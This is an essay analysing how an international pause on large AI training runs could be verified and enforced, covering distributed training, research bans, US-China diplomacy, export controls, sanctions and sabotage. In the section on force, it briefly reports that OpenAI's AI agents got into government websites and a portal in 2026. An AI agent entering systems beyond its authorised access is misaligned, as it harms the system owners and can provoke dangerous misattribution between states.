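In late 2024, Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using machines on three continents. The training data was a trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Prime Intellect reported that the chips spent about 83% of their time computing when the sites were spread around the world, compared with 96% when they were all in the United States. The total loss may be larger than the idle time suggests, because less frequent updates between sites can also slow the model's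 learning.

In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B reported training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the run used about:

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, almost half of MIRI's limit, and about a thousandth of the largest published estimate for a single model by 2025. Distributed training is therefore already a problem for a strict limit, but it remains far below a limit of 10²⁷.

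Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training across several sites makes any limit harder to enforce, since each site can be smaller than the whole cluster. MIRI's rule counts chips working on the same task as one cluster, but inspectors can't apply it to sites they haven't found. Spreading the work out also creates risks for a violator, because more people know about the sites, and the sites have to exchange data over links that somebody else may monitor.

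### Limits on research

To keep better algorithms from eroding the limit, Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. The second ban would presumably cover research on training over slow connections. They describe both bans as narrow but expect that the bans may have to expand.

The restrictions would be valuable even if they only slowed research. If they made the computation needed for a task fall 1.8-fold a year instead of threefold, a task that needed 100,000 chips would take 3.9 years, rather than 2.1, to need only 10,000. Open publication also helps every potential violator. If researchers stopped publishing, a secret laboratory would have to rely on its own ideas and whatever it could steal. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work, so nobody has shown that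 bans would slow progress by nearly this much.

Defining what the law forbids would be hard. A method that trains a model with less computation could help a hospital as well as a developer of superintelligence, and safety researchers often use the same techniques as researchers who make AI more capable. A narrow ban would leave gaps, while a broad one could stop much of the work that might allow the pause to end.

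A ban on ideas also raises free speech questions. American law already restricts some research on nuclear weapons, even when private citizens do it without government secrets. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It won a temporary order but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Machine learning has far more practitioners than bomb design did, and they have already published most of the basic methods.

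Enforcement is the most serious difficulty. Inspectors would depend on interviews and informants, and a government willing to hide a cluster could hide a research group more easily. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the current race creates more. Monitoring what scientists study is one way this abuse could happen. They also warn that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and the pause would leave today's models running.

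Research limits are therefore much easier to justify for a pause of decades than for a short one. For a pause of a year or two, governments could instead set the initial compute limit low enough to leave a margin for better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit meant to hold for two years would have to start at a ninth of the level governments consider dangerous.

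## Would the United States and China agree, and what if a state refused?

If the United States and China both wanted to stop very large training runs, inspectors could probably enforce a limit, though not one as low as in MIRI's draft treaty. In December 2026 neither government wanted to stop them. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

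### What the two governments say

The main calls for a slowdown have come from inside American AI companies. Some of their employees signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Amodei wasn't proposing a pause, and he expected progress to "still seem fast". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed.

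The Chinese foreign ministry responded two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. It also reports that President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive on the day of the ministry's response that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" and that the critics might be helping China.

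Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. But Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed the United States led China by at least a year and said he was "not looking to open it up". He is therefore unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. She also quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

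The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted the renting of AI chips to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

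Xi sounds more open to cooperation than Trump. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump told the other leaders there that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. China also promotes a World AI Cooperation Organization and a role for the United Nations. None of this is an offer to stop training, and Chinese AI executives have generally not asked for a slowdown. Nothing the two governments have agreed to so far requires them to shut down chips or allow inspections.

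American politics may be shifting. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of advanced AI systems. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The poll does not show that they would accept foreign inspections or give up a lead over China.

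### When would a government choose to pause?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact could work without trust if it had enforceable brakes. That is right for two governments that would both rather pause together than race. It is wrong for a government that would rather race alone, and a simple model shows why. Suppose a government gives these scores to the four possible outcomes:

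| | Rival pauses | Rival keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 3 | 0 |
| It keeps training | T | 1 |

T is the value it puts on training while its rival stands still. If p is the chance that the rival really pauses, the government does better by pausing when:

3p > T × p + (1 − p), or p > 1 ÷ (4 − T), for T below 3.

A government that thinks superintelligence would endanger everyone, whoever built it, might set T at 2. It would then pause if it thought the rival more likely than not to comply, and inspections could give it that confidence. A government that expects to control the technology and dominate its rival might set T at 4. It would keep training even if it were certain that the rival had stopped. It would change its mind only if other states made racing less attractive by threatening punishment, or if something convinced it that the technology was dangerous.

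The numbers are invented, but they separate two problems that people often treat as one. Better verification raises p but does not change T. Trump's remarks about keeping America's lead suggest that he highly values racing alone. Xi's preferences are harder to judge, because China is behind and a pause would keep it there.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei wants the United States to slow down while staying ahead of China. He argues that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead, so they should keep it as large as possible. He therefore asks Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to end Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His company, Anthropic, takes the same view in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which credits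 export controls with protecting America's advantage in computing power.

The United States probably has only a short lead over China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, but argues that the United States could slow down without a deal because Chinese companies would then have less to copy and would slow down too. Chinese developers learn from American ones, partly by training on the output of American models and partly by copying proven methods. The article estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

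ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability takes several times more computation than the last, so a developer that gives up chips loses less ground than one might expect. Suppose developers normally quadruple their training computation every year. Giving up half of it would then set them back by:

ln 2 ÷ ln 4 = 0.5 years.

A six-month delay is modest for a loss of half the chips, but it is nearly the whole US lead. The argument therefore depends heavily on Chinese companies slowing down as well. It also applies only to a slowdown. A pause of several years would outlast any lead anyone claims for the United States, including the two years Trump has mentioned, so it would need China's consent.

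Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans who fear losing the race will treat China's strengths in other areas as signs that it is about to catch up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might well spend more on chips and spy harder, which would make the lead feel less secure.

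### Do export controls make a pause easier or harder?

Export controls make a pause easier to verify because they have kept China's stock of AI chips small and slowed the growth of a Chinese supply chain that inspectors would have to monitor separately. They might also help persuade China to negotiate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both countries.

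Export controls give the United States leverage over China only if it is willing to lift them in return for something. Many supporters of the controls want to keep them whatever China does. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten them, which Congress may add to this year's defence legislation. That would make them harder to trade away, because a president can offer to change a regulation but would need Congress to repeal a law. Even if the United States were willing to lift the controls, it could hardly reward China for stopping training with unrestricted shipments of training chips. It would have to offer something else, such as chips for inference at inspected sites or lower tariffs.

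Export controls could make a pause harder to agree on, first because they create distrust. Chinese officials say the controls are meant to suppress their country's technology industry, so they have reason to see a proposal to limit training as another attempt to do so. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, attributes the November rule to domestic pressure and power struggles between American departments. If Beijing shares that view, it may doubt that the United States would keep its promises after the next scandal.

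The other drawback is a second chip supply chain in China. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. American sales records would reveal little about the chips China makes for itself, and American pressure on TSMC would do little to prevent their production. The more chips China can make alone, the more any pause depends on its government's cooperation.

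Lifting the controls now would probably not stop China from building its own chips. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 again, Beijing restricted imports of it, and when the United States later allowed sales of the H200, Chinese companies ordered few. This doesn't show whether China would have built its own chips as quickly if the United States had never imposed the controls.

The timing of the November rule is a weaker test. China threatened to retaliate, yet Xi met Trump two days later, and their trade truce still runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. New controls evidently don't prevent agreements that require small concessions, but nobody has tried to negotiate one that requires large concessions.

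The negotiations would provide the most useful evidence. If Chinese officials offered limits on training or access to data centres in exchange for chips, that would strongly support keeping the controls as leverage. If they refused even to discuss such limits until the controls ended, that would support the critics. The dialogue's current agenda may not produce either result. Bessent expected it to cover testing advanced models before release and warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

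### Sanctions and supply cut-offs

A treaty would need a response to states that cheat, refuse to join or leave. MIRI proposes to start by denying non-members AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop them from renting chips inside member states. Members could also ban imports of AI services from those countries, restrict other trade and refuse visas. Most countries depend on the United States, China or both for trade, so these measures could be very effective against a smaller state trying to build a large cluster from scratch.

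They would do much less about chips a state already had. MIRI expects those chips to wear out or become obsolete. But a study of Nvidia chips, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that operators replaced only about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a state would lose about 4% of its chips in ten years. Older chips may fail faster. Obsolescence would not help much, because an old chip can still perform as many operations as before, and better algorithms would make those operations more useful.

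Sanctions would also be far weaker against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and the two governments were still discussing supplies in September 2026. If either country imposed severe sanctions on the other for breaking a pause, it would suffer serious damage itself. Other states could not easily force the United States to comply, because they would have to give up access to its market and technology and, in many cases, its military protection.

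### Leaving the treaty

A state that left MIRI's treaty would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and doesn't make a departing state dismantle anything. MIRI's rule is better designed, but it relies most on a government's cooperation just after that government has decided to leave. If the government refused, it could use 100,000 H100s for a training run of more than 10²⁷ FLOP before the 12 months ended.

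MIRI's proposed treaty would also let members act against a former member that tried to build superintelligence. But under international law, a treaty does not ordinarily bind states outside it. The former member might call such action an attack, and many other governments might agree.

Mutual off-switches, such as chip licences that both governments must sign, would work without the help of a government that left the treaty. The other government could refuse to sign, which would stop the departing state's clusters within hours or days without damaging them, and they could restart after a settlement. But each government could also use the switch to coerce the other in unrelated disputes. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, Beijing could threaten to shut down the AI systems that American hospitals and banks use. Fear of such threats would give both governments a reason to hide some unlicensed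 chips, which the treaty is meant to prevent.

### Sabotage and force

MIRI's proposed responses escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks on the forbidden project, then to seizing or disabling its hardware, and in extreme cases to destroying it. MIRI would apply them to both members and non-members because it believes a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states restrain each other's AI development with threats instead of a treaty to stop training. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs, then launch cyberattacks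 on the power supply or cooling of its data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each state would expect this, none would make the attempt.

They argue that this situation already exists, because data centres are large, easy to find and hard to defend, and that governments should therefore make it more stable. Governments could state in advance which actions would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection so that rivals don't attack harmless projects.

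The scheme is attractive mainly because it doesn't need the agreement of a government that wants to race. In the model above, it lowers T by making a solo race likely to end in sabotage. But it depends on rivals recognising a dangerous project in time. Two governments could disagree about whether a training run is a bid for dominance or work on an ordinary product, which is much harder to judge than whether a nuclear missile has hit a city. A state that was unsure might attack too early, and one that feared an attack might bury its clusters or spread them among many sites. Sabotage also only delays a project, so the attacker might have to repeat it for years.

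The worst outcome would be a war between nuclear powers. A government that bombed a data centre in the United States or China would be attacking a nuclear-armed country to prevent a danger that country's leaders might not believe in. Even limited force can cut off the information a treaty relies on, as it did when bombing ended inspectors' access to Iran's damaged nuclear sites.

An accident could also be mistaken for an attack. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents got into an Australian government portal and several American government websites. If they had got into a Chinese military network instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether OpenAI had lost control of its software or Washington had ordered an attack. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September could help, and may turn out to be their most valuable agreement so far. It would be more useful if they defined in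 advance what counts as an incident.

### A coalition without every state

MIRI argues that a pause could begin without every country if the participating countries controlled chip production and most existing chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI computing power, or the equivalent of 3.6 million H100 chips. With 1% of that, or 36,000 H100s, a developer could exceed MIRI's proposed training limit in about 20 hours. The United States and China would therefore need other chip-owning countries to join quickly.

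Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would attract other states by offering access to its supervised clusters for permitted uses. Wealthier members would provide technical help and pay more of the costs. The United States and China would do most of the monitoring at first, when it is most expensive because there are few members and many countries to watch. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by these two could persuade nearly every state to join. They expect that if the two countries paused without global enforcement, the next closest developer would overtake them within a couple of years.

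Researchers, as well as chips, could move to a country outside the treaty, and companies could quietly send work there. MIRI proposes making it illegal for citizens of member states to fund, teach, supervise or publish forbidden research anywhere, and letting members arrest people who moved abroad to do it. It also proposes paying former AI developers to work on safer projects, so that other countries would have to offer more to hire them.

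MIRI cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and faced crippling sanctions, as an example of how the world can deal with states that defy a treaty. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite them. The world has survived that failure, whereas MIRI believes humanity would not survive one failure with superintelligence. By its own reasoning, a pause would have to work better than the treaty it takes as a model. For people who think the danger is smaller or grows gradually, a coalition that stopped most large training runs would still be worthwhile.

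Smaller countries would have little say in the rules. In MIRI's draft, an executive council governs the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who has power and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect the council to add other influential states. But the United States and China could agree to ease the limits for themselves while punishing other countries for exceeding them, and those countries would have no formal way to stop them.

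### Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

The coalition can't control chip production without TSMC's factories in Taiwan. But Taiwan could not easily sign the treaty, because China claims the island as its own territory and objects to treating it as a state. Although Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, the agency has inspected nuclear plants there for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States. AI inspectors could work under a similar arrangement if Beijing tolerated it.

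Taiwan would also have economic and security reasons to object. AI chips are among TSMC's most valuable products, and many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on the company gives other countries a reason to defend the island. A long pause that reduced demand for those chips would weaken that reason. Taiwan might also fear that Washington would trade away its support for the island to get China's signature.

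Under a pause, South Korea would lose sales of memory chips and the Netherlands would lose sales of lithography machines. Both have accepted limits on exports to China, but a pause would also reduce sales to American customers, who buy far more AI hardware. Their cooperation is valuable enough that they could demand compensation or a seat on the council. Granting both would make the treaty fairer and probably more durable, although the council would take longer to change its rules.

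### Lost benefits

The strongest domestic objection to a pause is that it would delay benefits people want. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. MIRI's draft would preserve some of this progress, since it would let people keep using existing models and could permit larger training runs for medicine. But developers don't know in advance which general improvements will matter for medicine.

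A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a quarter of those deaths, so that each year of delay cost 15 million lives. Among 8.2 billion people, that is the same expected loss as an increase in the chance of human extinction of:

15 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.2 percentage points.

A one-year pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than that to save lives on balance, and a 20-year pause by about 3.7 percentage points. These figures leave out future generations, whose interests would favour the pause, and the possibility that AI does much less for medicine than assumed. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%. If that is right, even a long pause could be justified, but only if researchers used the time to make AI much safer. People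 who put the risk well below 1% should reject a pause of decades, even if inspections improved.

### Surveillance and control over computing

A strict pause would also restrict people who had done nothing dangerous. Inspectors would interview researchers, auditors would work inside selected organisations, and governments would discourage some specialists from travelling. Few people can advance the most capable models, so the most intrusive checks might affect only a small number at first. If better algorithms made smaller clusters dangerous, governments would have to watch many more universities and businesses.

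Governments would also gain control over who may use large amounts of computing power. MIRI's draft would put any cluster larger than 16 H100s under supervision. A government could abuse that power by refusing computing time to a university that criticised it or by favouring companies owned by its supporters. Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, since a government or company with far superior AI could dominate everyone else. Both sides of that comparison are speculative. Legislators could reduce the risk of abuse under a pause by requiring public reasons for each refusal, letting users appeal to independent courts, and making the emergency powers expire unless the legislature votes to renew them. Those protections would work better in the United States than in China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party.

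A pause might also protect the companies that are already ahead. Anyone could keep selling models trained before the pause, but a new competitor could not train a better one. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, in the largest public offering in history, so its investors could gain from a rule that kept its models among the best available. They could also lose a lot if the company could never improve those models. These financial interests are a reason to examine the details of any AI company's proposal, such as which existing models it would exempt, but they don't show that the danger is invented.
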